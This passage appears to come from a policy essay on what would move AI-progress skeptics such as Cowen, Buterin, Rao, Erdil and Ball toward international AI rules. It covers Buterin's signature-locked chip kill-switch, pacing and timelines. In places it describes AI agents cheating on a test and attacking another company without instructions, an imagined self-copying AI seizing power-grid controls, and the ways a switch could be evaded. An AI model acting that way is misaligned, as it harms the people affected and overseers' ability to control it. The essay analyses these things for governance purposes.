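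The July 2026 version of the paper is much less dismissive. Yields fell in both versions, but Andrews and Farboodi (2026) now cover 30 releases between November 2022 and December 2025, and they find that the falls are concentrated around releases that forecasters took as good news about the pace of AI. They conclude that investors may take the possibility of transformative AI seriously after all. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, written with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, also questions whether the fall in yields is bad news for AI-driven growth.

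One reason for the confusion may be that growth comes in different forms, as Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects. If AI gives people more of what they already have, an extra dollar later will matter less to them. But if it creates things that nobody can buy today, such as a cure for dementia, people may save more to buy them, which would push rates down. A falling rate could then be good news about AI, and the simple formula would give the wrong sign. Interest rates are a poor trigger for an international rule because experts can read the same change in opposite ways.

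### Why nobody can collect on extinction

The most direct market test would be a contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out next year, but its price couldn't measure the risk, because the buyer could never spend the dollar and the seller would never have to pay. At a 5 per cent risk, a fair price might seem to be 5 cents, yet the contract would be worth nothing to the buyer, as it would at a 50 per cent risk.

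Cowen accepts that puts would be worthless if the world ended suddenly, but adds that someone who bought them from savings would die without having consumed any less. That is true if the money would otherwise have stayed in the bank, but someone who expected the world to end could have spent it instead.

Bryan Caplan, an economist who scoffs at the idea of AI-driven extinction, bets against it by paying first, because the other side couldn't collect if the world ended. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), he explains that he gave Greg Colburn $250. If the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030, Colburn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation. Caplan made a bet on the same terms in 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning about AI.

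This bet is in effect a loan. Repaying double in under four years means a real interest rate of at least 19 per cent a year, compared with about 6 per cent for the 2017 bet. Ignoring interest, Colburn gains on average only if the chance of the world ending by 2030 is above 50 per cent. Even then, he would do better with an ordinary bank loan at a lower rate, which he also wouldn't have to repay if the world ended. His willingness to bet is good evidence that he is sincere, but not that he is right. Even someone who sees a 10 per cent chance of extinction, which most people would find terrifying, should turn the bet down.

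### No rule attached to either demand

Cowen has not said that he would support joint testing, a limit on computing power or any other international rule if a researcher published a model he accepted, or if the price of put options soared because investors feared AI. His demands are at most implied conditions for supporting such rules. They concern whether people should believe in the danger, and he has separate reasons for doubting that governments could do anything about it.

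In the 2023 essay, he wrote that he didn't think any options for international cooperation were available, since countries couldn't even revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine. The US-China agreement on talks and an incident channel has since shown that some cooperation is possible, though only of the weakest kind. In his August 2026 article, he answered "Not much" to the question of what could stop AI or slow it significantly. That answer depends on economics and politics, so a better model of extinction wouldn't change it. Such a model might persuade him to fund more research, since he supports work on alignment and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

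In 2023, Aschenbrenner shared much of this pessimism about treaties. He put the risk of an existential catastrophe at about 5 per cent over 20 years, yet he considered an international halt unrealistic. When technology improves quickly, he argued, a country that breaks an arms agreement can soon overtake the countries that keep it. But he thought a temporary pause might become justified and feasible after an AI equivalent of the September 11 attacks, or if evaluators found credible evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat.

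Only the evaluators' finding could count as early evidence. Aschenbrenner named ARC Evals (now METR) as the sort of group that might produce such evidence. METR investigated the Hugging Face intrusion.

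## Vitalik Buterin: a worldwide limit on computing power as a last resort

In January 2025 Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, described a worldwide switch that could turn off most of the computing power used for AI for a year or two. He explained how the chips would work but was much vaguer about the evidence that would justify it, whereas Cowen asks for particular kinds of evidence without attaching an international rule to them. The switch would be a binding limit, close to the top of the scale from talks to a ban. It is a surprising proposal from someone who thinks technology and economic growth have been "massively good for humanity".

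### Defence without a single defender

Buterin introduced d/acc in late 2023 in *My techno-optimism*, an essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. He agrees with Andreessen that delaying technology does great harm, but he considers AI fundamentally different from other technologies and in need of unique care. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. "Differential" means speeding up some technologies more than others, starting with those that are more useful for defence than for attack.

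Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, a follow-up essay, matches these defences to the ways an AI system might take over the world:

| What the AI might do | Kind of defence | Technologies to speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Hack computers | Cyber-defence | Secure hardware, and mathematical proofs that software does what it should |
| Start a plague | Bio-defence | Air filters, pocket virus tests, vaccines whose recipe anyone can use |
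| Persuade people to trust it, or to distrust each other | Information defence | Prediction markets, and Community Notes (corrections that users add to posts on X) |

Buterin imagines a new virus in 2042. Filters already clean most indoor air, a pocket tester beeps when it detects the virus, and about 60 per cent of people then wear a mask or stay at home if they are infected. Each case leads to fewer than one new case on average, so the outbreak dies out within two months without a lockdown.

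Buterin wants defence to be decentralised because he fears a single controller of AI as well as uncontrolled AI. According to Unchained, he complained in 2023 that too many plans from both camps in the AI debate gave a small group "extreme and opaque power". He thinks central authorities are often the source of the danger. He cites COVID-19, which he says may have started with government-funded research, and which the World Health Organization took years to describe as airborne.

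But unlike Verdon, Buterin doesn't think spreading AI widely is enough either. He argues that if attacking is easier than defending, either people face a constant risk of catastrophe, or someone offers to protect them and then stays in charge permanently. He also rejects a general slowdown because whoever cheats most would get ahead, though he accepts that restraint can work for a time, as it has with nuclear weapons.

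### Liability first

Buterin found the criticism of his 2023 essay from people who work on AI safety most compelling. They said his defences would be fine if the world had 50 years to build them, but human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence might follow three years after that. Buterin conceded that he had offered no specific way to slow down dangerous AI. He then considered what regulation he would support if the risk were high and superintelligence might arrive in five years.

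He began by criticizing existing proposals. SB-1047, a California bill, would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train, or $10 million to adapt from an existing model. He disagreed with critics who called it a threat to open-source AI, since it covered only the most powerful models. In hindsight, he thought the bill relied too much on the technology of the day. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained a leading model for about $6 million, and developers were starting to spend more on running models and less on training them.

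His other worry was that governments exempt their own armed forces from safety rules. He considers militaries the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, so the rules would not cover the most dangerous users.

Buterin's first choice is therefore liability, which doesn't depend on a particular measure of AI progress. He would hold mainly users liable, because they decide what to do with a model and would pay more for one that reliably follows instructions. Some users couldn't pay for the damage from a disaster or couldn't be identified, so he would also consider liability for the companies that offer or develop the model.

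More unusually, he suggests liability for the owners of equipment that an AI takes over while doing something catastrophic. The July intrusion wasn't catastrophic, but under a broader version of this rule Hugging Face might have had to pay for harm that OpenAI's agents did through its computers. That seems harsh on a victim, but it would give every company with a large network a reason to secure it, which is the aim of d/acc.

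He also likes the idea of a "tax" on control, under which developers who keep control of a model must use some of that control for safety. However, a developer could avoid the tax by publishing the model's weights.

Liability doesn't reach militaries, as Buterin admits, so he has a second proposal in case it is too weak.

### How the switch would work

The goal is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by about 90 to 99 per cent for one to two years at a critical moment. Buterin thinks a year in "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. He mentions simpler ways to do this, such as registering AI hardware and verifying its location, but prefers to build the limit into the chips:

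1. Manufacturers put a small, tamper-resistant chip into industrial AI hardware, but not into consumer devices.
2. Once a week, three major international bodies each publish a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. At least one of the bodies must have no military ties.
3. The hardware keeps running only if it receives all three signatures.
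4. If any signature is missing, the hardware stops.

The signatures would be the same for every device, so a body that wanted to keep one friendly laboratory running would have to publish a signature that kept the laboratory's rivals running too. Buterin suggests that the hardware could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter, so that nobody could pass them to a favoured user in secret.

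This all-or-nothing design is Buterin's answer to military exemptions. If a law ordered data centres to shut down, a government could add an exception for its air force. With the switch, the air force's chips would need the same signatures as everyone else's. Officials could still order special chips without the lock, so exemptions would be harder but not impossible. Buterin would use random inspections to check that the locks were in place.

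Buterin contrasts this with the position Aschenbrenner took after his exchange with Cowen. In Buterin's summary, Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to race to a decisive advantage and then force China to accept a limit on its AI hardware. Buterin thinks this plan combines the dangers of a race with those of central control. If the world has to limit people, he writes, it is better to limit everyone "on an equal footing".

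### One trigger to build it and another to use it

Buterin's proposal requires two decisions, and he gives a different condition for each:

| Decision | Buterin's condition | Can people observe it early? |
|---|---|---|
| Build the switch | He becomes convinced that the world needs something more "muscular" than liability | Unclear, because he names no evidence that would convince him |
| Use the switch | "Warning signs" that nearly superintelligent AI is starting to do things that risk catastrophic damage | Yes in principle, because the damage need not have happened |

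The condition for using the switch is one of the better ones a skeptic of AI regulation has offered. It concerns AI's behaviour and requires only a risk of catastrophe, so the switch could be used before anyone dies. The condition also comes with a specific rule.

The condition's weakness is that "nearly superintelligent" and "warning signs" are matters of judgment. By November 2026 AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Buterin noted in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), and hundreds of agents had attacked another company without instructions. Someone could argue that this already meets the condition, or that it doesn't because the agents were cheating on a test and Hugging Face contained them. Three international bodies would probably have the same argument, so they would need to agree on examples beforehand, perhaps including an AI system that copies itself to outside computers and resists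 removal.

The condition for building the switch matters more, because locks on new chips would not affect chips already in use. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year and, from a certain date, every new industrial chip has a lock. After three years, old chips would still provide an eighth of the total, so the switch could cut at most 87.5 per cent. Reaching Buterin's 90 per cent would take about three years and four months, and reaching 99 per cent would take more than six and a half years. Retiring old chips would shorten the wait, but it would begin only after governments had negotiated the scheme and engineers had designed the lock.

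Governments that wait for the warning signs before ordering the locks will therefore have a switch that controls almost nothing. Amodei's forecast of a possible disaster within 6 to 12 months leaves far too little time to build it. Anyone who wants this option has to support building it while the danger is still in dispute. They can cite Buterin's argument that having the switch would do developers little harm until someone used it.

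### An imagined shutdown

Suppose that in 2033 the three signing bodies are a new AI inspectorate, a nuclear agency and an association of scientific academies with no military ties. (Buterin doesn't name any bodies.) Evaluators in two countries report that an AI system has copied itself into outside data centres and gained access to the controls of several power grids, though it hasn't turned anything off.

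The inspectorate and the nuclear agency want more information, but the academies decide the warning is serious enough to refuse to sign the following Monday. The chips need all three signatures to keep running, so the academies' refusal is enough to stop them.

Industrial AI chips then stop in Texas, Inner Mongolia and everywhere else. This halts training runs, as well as chatbots, coding agents and military systems that use the same hardware. Phones, laptops and servers without AI chips keep working, and people can still run small AI models on them. Some old or hidden data centres also keep running, which is partly why Buterin aims for 90 to 99 per cent rather than 100.

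The system leaves almost a week between the report and the shutdown, which may be too long, since the agents in the July intrusion organised themselves in less time. Buterin hopes that cutting computing power by a factor of 10 to 100 could decide a fast battle between people and a runaway AI. For that, the signatures would have to expire daily or even hourly, which would make an accidental shutdown more likely.

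During the pause, engineers repair the power grids' software, and governments install air filters and stockpile vaccines. Safety researchers have a harder time because the pause also stops the chips they need to study advanced models. They could use any hardware still running, but exempting them would break the all-or-nothing rule. Buterin's pause therefore does more for society's defences than for research on the AI itself, while Amodei's version of pacing puts more emphasis on that research.

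Restarting requires all three signatures again. If the academies still refused after two years, the chips would stay off, so a treaty would need rules for ending the pause as well as starting it.

### Signatures, evasion and the cost to users

The most obvious difficulty is that any one of the signing bodies could threaten to stop the world's AI unless it got more money or a political concession. A shutdown could also be accidental. If each body had a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing its signature in a given week, because of a cyberattack or a broken server, the chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year would be about 14 per cent. If the hardware needed only two of the three signatures, the chance would fall to about 0.02 per cent, but two bodies could then overrule a third that had seen a real danger.

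Buterin's main protection against abuse is that the bodies can't choose whom to stop. A corrupt regulator usually gains power by helping friends and hurting enemies, and the switch allows neither. Verdon would still object to a central veto, but this one is much less useful to a would-be monopolist than a licensing agency. Buterin's own complaint about the World Health Organization is harder to answer, because an international body that took years to recognise how a virus spreads might also be slow to recognise a dangerous AI. Requiring all three signatures helps, since only one body has to notice the danger.

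A shutdown makes evasion more attractive. If a government secretly owns unlocked chips with 2 per cent of the world's computing power, they give it little advantage while everyone else's chips are running. After a 95 per cent cut, the same chips would make up 40 per cent of what was left. Buterin himself objects to a general slowdown because it lets cheats get ahead.

Coinlive reported that one critic called the plan naive without military enforcement, which the critic thought would never happen. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting but replied that almost every proposal for dealing with very powerful AI is difficult. This is true, but it answers only people who have a different plan for the same danger, because someone who doubts the danger can choose to do nothing.

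Buterin's proposal would have little effect on ordinary users before a shutdown. It leaves out consumer hardware, partly to avoid "spy chips or kill switches in consumer laptops", and he thinks the nuisance of going online every week for a signature would discourage anyone from adding the lock to consumer devices later. He also doesn't want to force harsh measures on small countries. In December 2025 he proposed the switch as an alternative to Senator Sanders's call for a moratorium on data centres. According to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call To Pause AI*, he preferred to prepare an emergency control now and slow AI only if the risks became more acute. He thought limits on very large facilities could make development safer without holding back smaller projects.

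A shutdown would be much more disruptive. Phones would still work, but many of their AI services run in data centres and would stop. If hospitals, banks and power companies came to depend on those services, turning them off without warning could itself cause serious damage. A treaty could reduce this danger by requiring essential services to keep a backup that works without industrial AI chips. Buterin doesn't estimate the damage from a shutdown, which would grow as more of the economy came to rely on AI.

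He accepts that the switch is only a "temporary stopgap". He expects that in about five years a laptop will be able to do what a supercomputer can do today. Better methods would also weaken the cut while it was in force. If they let each chip do six times as much useful work every year, developers with a tenth of their old computing power would be back where they started after about 15 months, and those with a hundredth after about two and a half years. Research would probably slow down without chips for experiments, so the pause might last longer. Still, the figures suggest that Buterin's one to two years is about the longest delay a cut of this size can reliably provide.

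### The case against racing for safety's sake

On 28 November 2026, Buterin returned to the question of who should control AI with *Contra Scott on SURA*, a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the view that people who think their AI company is building something that could end the world should quit immediately and tell the media and governments why.

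*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes Plan A as a global pause, ideally for decades. Under Plan C, which is for a world that fails to agree on a pause, the companies that care most about safety would stay as far ahead as possible and then pause together just before superintelligence. They would use their lead to make the most advanced AI safe and release it at the last moment before a less careful company caught up. Alexander thinks SURA would sacrifice Plan C for little or no increase in the chance of Plan A.

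Buterin replies that Plan C amounts to the same thing as a cruder plan for American dominance. In both, people who consider themselves the good guys hurry to build a dangerous technology before the bad guys do. He uses Alexander's earlier distinction between asymmetric weapons, such as logical argument, which work better for people who are right, and symmetric weapons, such as violence, which work equally well for anyone. He considers racing symmetric because any company or country can tell itself that it deserves to win.

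This matters because Plan C depends on trust between the leading laboratories. Suppose laboratories A and B are level and C is six months behind. If A and B trust each other, both can stop for nearly six months to work on safety. If each thinks the other is reckless, neither has a lead it can use for safety work. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that Buterin expects this kind of mistrust even among laboratories that all claim to protect the public. He also doubts that a company can count on aligning a very powerful system or keeping control of it during a race.

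In an answer quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, so he and Buterin disagree mainly about what to do if one can't be arranged. Alexander compares SURA to asking Ukraine to surrender because war is evil, or asking a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace prefers the analogy of a militia that plans to overthrow the Mexican government before drug cartels can, and promises to restore democracy later. Pace says the government should arrest both groups.

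Alexander's comparisons work best if the other racers will certainly continue, while Pace's works best if a government can stop everyone, as an international limit is supposed to allow. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests a middle option in which a company could stop its own research, invite others to join, and start again if they didn't. The company would test whether rivals are willing to stop while giving up much less than it would by surrendering, though Irving admits that companies aren't used to acting on such ambiguous evidence.

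### A wide coalition

Buterin thinks the AI community around San Francisco has moved from "large-coalition" thinking (looking for rules that very different groups could accept) to "small-coalition" thinking (trying to put a trusted few in charge). He asks readers to consider that their opponents may have equally good reasons to believe they are right. This also matters in practice for treaties, because China has little reason to sign an agreement meant to preserve an American lead.

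He has a similar objection to promises that AI companies will share their wealth. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports his concern that such plans could mainly benefit citizens of the company's home country and give most people elsewhere no enforceable claim. A government with no share in the benefits and no say in the risks would have good reason to build its own AI or support a rival.

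He favours an alternative that combines distributed defences, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. He has also suggested a "transparent sandbox" that would physically split a model's weights between jurisdictions, so no single organisation held them all. As with the three signatures, each participant would depend on the others, and nobody would have to trust one country with the whole system.

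Buterin also sympathises with laboratories in China and elsewhere that publish their models' weights, because open models give other countries access to defensive tools and reduce the power of the leading companies. This view fits d/acc, but published weights would make his switch less effective. A shutdown could stop data centres from running a published model at scale, but it couldn't remove copies from consumer hardware. A dangerous model small enough to run there would keep working even if the three bodies withheld their signatures.

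## Venkatesh Rao, Ege Erdil and Dean Ball: how far supporters of AI progress have moved

Since January 2025, Buterin has combined enthusiasm for technology with a plan for a worldwide limit on computing power. Three other supporters of AI progress have also discussed slowing AI or coordinating it between countries. Venkatesh Rao is an essayist with a long-running blog, Ege Erdil is a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Dean Ball drafted much of the Trump administration's AI policy and now works for OpenAI. We can check what skeptics say would change their views against what has actually changed the views of people like these.

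A person can change their mind about one part of the case for a slowdown without changing it about the others. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* identifies three claims in the July letter from AI company employees: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that building the option to slow down is a good response. Most arguments about evidence concern the first two. Rao's argument mainly concerns the third, because it suggests a slowdown would have smaller downsides than accelerationists usually assume.

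### Rao's claim that slower is faster

Rao (2026) gives his thesis in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapting a saying popular with soldiers. Someone who panics while reloading a rifle fumbles and takes longer than someone who stays calm. Similarly, a deliberate pace could bring people to advanced AI sooner than a race would.

Whether that is true depends on how often racing causes accidents and how long each accident holds everyone up. Suppose that developers who race have a 20 per cent chance each year of an accident that makes governments halt the work. Developers who pace themselves work at 80 per cent of full speed but have only a 2 per cent chance. Over many years, their average speeds would be:

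| Length of each halt | Racing | Pacing |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 83% of full speed | 78% |
| Three years | 63% | 75% |

On these invented figures, pacing is better if a halt would last longer than about 17 months. Halts that long have happened in other industries. Boeing hurried the 737 MAX into service to compete with a new Airbus, and after two crashes American regulators grounded it for 20 months.

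AI has had nothing comparable. After the events of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted some work, added safeguards and resumed. An accelerationist could reasonably conclude that accidents cause only short delays and that racing is still faster. A worse accident with a longer political backlash would make Rao's thesis more convincing, but too late to prevent that accident.

The thesis also gives accelerationists a reason to want a common rule. A company that races keeps the whole benefit if it succeeds, but if it causes a disaster, governments may halt its careful rivals too. The same applies between countries, since a disaster at a Chinese laboratory could easily turn American voters against AI. So even a developer that cares only about speed has a reason to want the others to be careful.

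Rao seems to have reached this position without accepting the usual fears about AI. Two weeks before the pacing essay, Rao (2026) complained in *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident Analyses* of "metanarrative pathologies" in how people discussed the Hugging Face intrusion. (Walter Mitty is a mild man in a James Thurber story who daydreams that he is a hero.) In May, he had blamed the appeal of the idea of "general intelligence" on "a costly category error". In late October, after endorsing pacing, he compared panic about AI to the anxiety that accompanied early capitalism.

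Rao first posted the essay on 13 September, the day after Amodei's proposal appeared, which suggests that the proposal prompted it. If so, a new policy idea influenced him more than the July intrusion did, though the timing alone doesn't prove this. He may also never have opposed pacing, and had no reason to write about it until it became a serious proposal.

Four days later, Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, criticised the people most likely to run a slowdown. He describes a network of effective altruists (who try to do the most good with their money and careers), rationalists, AI safety researchers and parts of the AI industry. He has been friendly with many of them for nearly 20 years and considers their aims mostly good. But he says they express uncertainty well in numbers while being "remarkably bad at sustaining deeper forms of doubt" about the framework that produces the numbers. Someone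 may lower a probability from 80 to 60 per cent without asking whether people in another discipline or moral tradition have noticed something the calculation can't include. He thinks the network's growing power over AI needs checks and balances.

This implies that the pacing should not be left only to the AI safety community. METR, a likely supplier of embedded evaluators, came out of that community, so relying only on such evaluators would increase the power Rao wants to check. Joint testing by two governments would be better in this respect, because Chinese officials have no attachment to effective altruism.

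Rao's endorsement of pacing doesn't by itself commit him to an international rule, because pacing could mean a voluntary wait by one company or a treaty with inspectors. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) says pacing differs from a pause because it means choosing a speed, faster when institutions can cope and slower when they can't. But he says the main problem with pacing is that "no one knows what that means" in practice. This vagueness lets opponents attack a version nobody proposed and supporters promise benefits no actual rule would deliver. Leicht expects governments to try pacing soon anyway and fears they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has designed a better one.

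### Erdil, Kokotajlo and a one-in-five chance

Erdil once had little reason to want a treaty. In April 2025 he co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aimed to automate all work. In an interview that month, he said he expected that AI would not be able to do every remote job until around 2045. In October he and his co-founders argued in *The Future of AI Is Already Written* that full automation was inevitable and that people could choose only whether to hasten it or let others achieve it first.

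In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Erdil together with Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027* whose group, the AI Futures Project, favours a long slowdown. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, writes that he had expected a debate but that they agreed much more than he thought they would. Their main disagreement was about the chance of an "intelligence explosion" that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20 per cent, Kokotajlo at more than 50. (In the conversation itself, Erdil gave a range of 10 to 20 per cent over the next three years.)

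Erdil traces the disagreement to the idea of a software-only singularity. In this form of recursive self-improvement, AI systems use a roughly fixed supply of chips and real-world data more and more efficiently, delivering perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to consider this likely.

The scenario is demanding because ten years of progress in six months means working 20 times as fast. If a fifth of the time in every research project goes on experiments that nobody can speed up without more chips, even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only five times as fast. To reach 20 times, those experiments must take up 5 per cent of the time or less. People who expect an explosion reply that AI researchers would find experiments that need fewer chips, but nobody has yet tested this in a fully automated laboratory.

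Kokotajlo thinks AI companies will probably fully automate their research in 2027, though it could take until 2028 or 2029. After that, he expects rapid progress to remove many of the weaknesses of current systems, such as how much data they need to learn something. He thinks people will probably lose control of AI unless the companies slow down substantially, but he doesn't think it likely that everyone will be dead in a couple of years.

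Patel reports that both men regard the gap between their probabilities as fairly small and think the world needs a sensible plan either way. He also reports their view that the United States should stop antagonising China if making superintelligence go well will require some kind of global treaty. Erdil has thus accepted only that a treaty may be necessary and that American policy shouldn't make one impossible. That supports talks, the weakest kind of international rule, but doesn't commit him to supporting a binding limit.

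He still thinks it is too early for an immediate pause. One reason, which Patel quoted in the episode's subtitle, is that "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A pause that most voters consider pointless could collapse at the first sign of economic pain, and people might then refuse a second one when they needed it more. Leicht similarly worries that halting AI could mean resuming later in a worse position.

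But waiting for people to understand is risky even on Erdil's own numbers. If his 20 per cent is spread evenly over the 25 months between the conversation and 2029, the chance that the explosion begins within the first year is about 10 per cent. With Kokotajlo's figure, taken as 50 per cent, it is 24 per cent. Erdil could answer that an explosion isn't the same as a catastrophe, and that a year of better public understanding might make a treaty much stronger. Still, a government that accepted his estimate would have good reason to start negotiating and building inspection tools during that year.

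Kokotajlo's group prefers the opposite order, with a pause before public agreement. Lifland says it wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the group would resume as slowly as it could without losing the race. Erdil's support for better relations with China is compatible with either order.

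Another crux is whether AI systems that greatly outnumber and outthink people will treat them well. Current models mostly seem nice, but the two men disagree about how well that predicts the behaviour of later models. Evidence that models reliably become less considerate as they become more capable could therefore matter to Erdil, because it would make present good behaviour a much weaker reason for calm. He hasn't said that such a finding would make him support a pause.

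In the conversation, Erdil and Kokotajlo also made forecasts that people can check by the end of 2027. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. If only Erdil's forecast comes true, Kokotajlo's view will look worse, although he allowed for a later date. If AI companies automate their research in 2027, Erdil will quickly have to reconsider his doubts.

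He now expects full automation in 2040. That is a small change from the 2045 he gave for remote work, and the two dates measure different things, so it can't explain much by itself. The 20 per cent is more important, because someone can expect full automation in 2040 and still want governments to prepare for a one-in-five chance of something extraordinary before 2029. Rapid AI progress is a plausible cause of his interest in a treaty, but so is a closer look at what an unlikely explosion would mean.

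### Ball's support for transparency

In 2024, when he was a research fellow at Mercatus, Ball was a leading critic of SB-1047, the California safety bill. That October, he and Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI earlier in the year, wrote an article for TIME. They proposed that AI companies disclose important capabilities of models still in development, publish the principles they train models to follow, explain why they consider a system safe, and protect employees who report dangers. Ball leaned libertarian and Kokotajlo feared losing control of AI, but they could agree on these measures because neither had to accept the other's forecast, and better information would help show which of them was right.

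Ball went to work at the White House in 2025. In *Biography*, he describes himself as the primary staff drafter of America's AI Action Plan, which the administration published that July. The plan called for the federal government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks and for screening of DNA orders. It also called for exporting American AI to allies and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. These were the administration's positions, and Ball may not have held all of them himself.

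After Ball left government, California passed a narrower law, SB-53, which requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Ball credited the drafters with respecting technical reality and showing some restraint. The law's better design won him over, but it is just as accurate to say that the law moved towards his position, since he had wanted transparency for at least a year.

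Dean Ball rejected a ban on superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition until there was strong public support for building superintelligence and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. Ball considered the statement too vague to turn into policy, and he worried that enforcing a worldwide ban would require an authority with dangerous power over the technology. The following month he debated Max Tegmark, the institute's president, who wanted AI companies to show that their systems were safe before selling them, as drug makers must. Ball opposed that kind of advance approval.

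In Mounk's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, from early 2026, Ball explains the alternative, starting with two old institutions, markets and liability. Markets encourage companies to develop AI aggressively, and liability makes them build in safeguards because people they harm can sue. Where those leave gaps, he would wait for harms to emerge and then pass narrow laws against them. He thinks people who try to predict the harms in advance are usually wrong, "maybe especially the smartest", and notes that the EU's AI Act doesn't address many of the things American voters now worry about.

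Like permissionless innovation, this approach relies on trial and error, so it works much better for harms like bad medical advice from a chatbot than for catastrophes. Ball's own example of surveillance also shows how existing law can fail without anyone breaking it. American agencies may legally buy and analyse a lot of commercial data about citizens. Human analysts were once too expensive to use on ordinary people, but AI agents make the analysis almost free, so the law protects privacy less than it used to.

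Ball's distrust of government had a recent cause. The Defense Department had signed a contract with Anthropic that barred the use of Anthropic's models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused to drop those restrictions, the department designated it a supply chain risk, a label usually meant for firms such as Huawei. Ball, who had served in the same administration, condemned the decision. He thought AI was "pretty close to something like Superintelligence" and should stay in private hands under light regulation. Believing that very powerful AI is near therefore doesn't always lead people to support stronger rules, and it makes Ball see more risk in giving governments control.

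### Ball at OpenAI

In *That Untravell'd World*, Ball (2026) announced in June that he would join OpenAI on 6 July as Head of Strategic Futures. His team works on the company's frontier AI policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). He also kept a role at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. On The Cognitive Revolution podcast that same week, in *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* (2026), he raised concerns about testing by intelligence agencies and argued against leaving frontier AI decisions to a small circle of officials. Joint testing with China would probably need such officials, so its supporters would have to answer this objection.

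In August, Ball (2026) launched his team's blog with *Introducing Intelligence Age*, in which he asked how to restructure a free society to preserve individual rights and agency. He opened with James Madison's warning against trusting "parchment barriers" to contain power. Madison meant that written limits don't enforce themselves, a common objection to treaties too. Ball's use of the warning suggests that he would ask who could make the parties to any agreement keep it, and who could restrain the enforcer.

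By October, Ball was publicly predicting that AI incidents would get worse in "severity, scale, and speed". The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he said this in a lecture, where he also described a wave of newly discovered security flaws. Earlier that month, a hacker had used AI agents to breach more than a hundred company websites. Ball expected much of frontier AI governance to be "built in a state of crisis".

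This is roughly what we would expect if governments followed his advice to act after harms appear. A law written during a crisis may also be the broad, hasty kind he dislikes. Governments could avoid some of this by drafting narrow emergency powers beforehand, with clear triggers and expiry dates, and using them only after an incident. An international version would be an incident channel with agreed thresholds.

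In the lecture, Ball rejected the "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will inevitably take over the running of companies and governments. He argued that people who held this view five or ten years ago would have expected today's AI to cause far more unemployment than it has. He came closest to saying what would overturn his broader view when he said that if autonomous AI companies began to outcompete human ones, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window."

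People could roughly observe whether Ball's condition had been met by tracking how many firms operate without human managers and whether those firms take customers from similar firms that people run. A single profitable AI-run shop wouldn't be enough evidence, but a whole industry would be hard to dismiss. The evidence might arrive before anyone lost control of the machines. But it might also come too late, because a system that can run a company better than people can may already be able to resist human control. Ball attached no rule to the condition, so it's unclear whether he would then accept a treaty, a domestic licence or something else.

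### Whether a new job explains a new view

Timing alone doesn't show that a new job changed someone's opinion, even when the job is an obvious explanation. It also helps to ask whether the opinion came before the job and whether it suits the employer. Ball supported transparency and opposed a ban well before OpenAI hired him, and he still distrusted government control afterward, so there is little sign that the job changed his views.

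OpenAI's public position has in some ways moved further than Ball's. Its official account supported the July letter on pacing. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a September statement in which Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised independent evaluators employee-like access. In his lecture six weeks later, Ball warned about crises and defended human control, but the Crimson's account doesn't mention him arguing for a slowdown. If he argues for one later, critics will have reason to ask whether his employer influenced him. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when it recruited him (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*), and investors may prefer predictable rules to a sudden crackdown.

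Erdil's interests are harder to connect with his views. He left a start-up that wanted to automate all work and joined a large company that also profits from AI. Google DeepMind's Hassabis had endorsed Amodei's essay, but Erdil still thinks it is too early to pause. Rao, who describes himself as an individual blogger with no grand ambitions, has less to gain from either side.

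## Could the evidence arrive before serious damage?

Ball expects much of AI governance to come out of crises, and Erdil wants more people to understand the stakes before anyone pauses. Either approach can work only if evidence of danger arrives while governments can still act on it. The table compares each skeptic's condition on the same four questions, starting with conditions about the danger and ending with those about whoever would enforce a rule.

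| Author | Condition | Stated or implied | Observable? | Early? | Possible to meet? | Committed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
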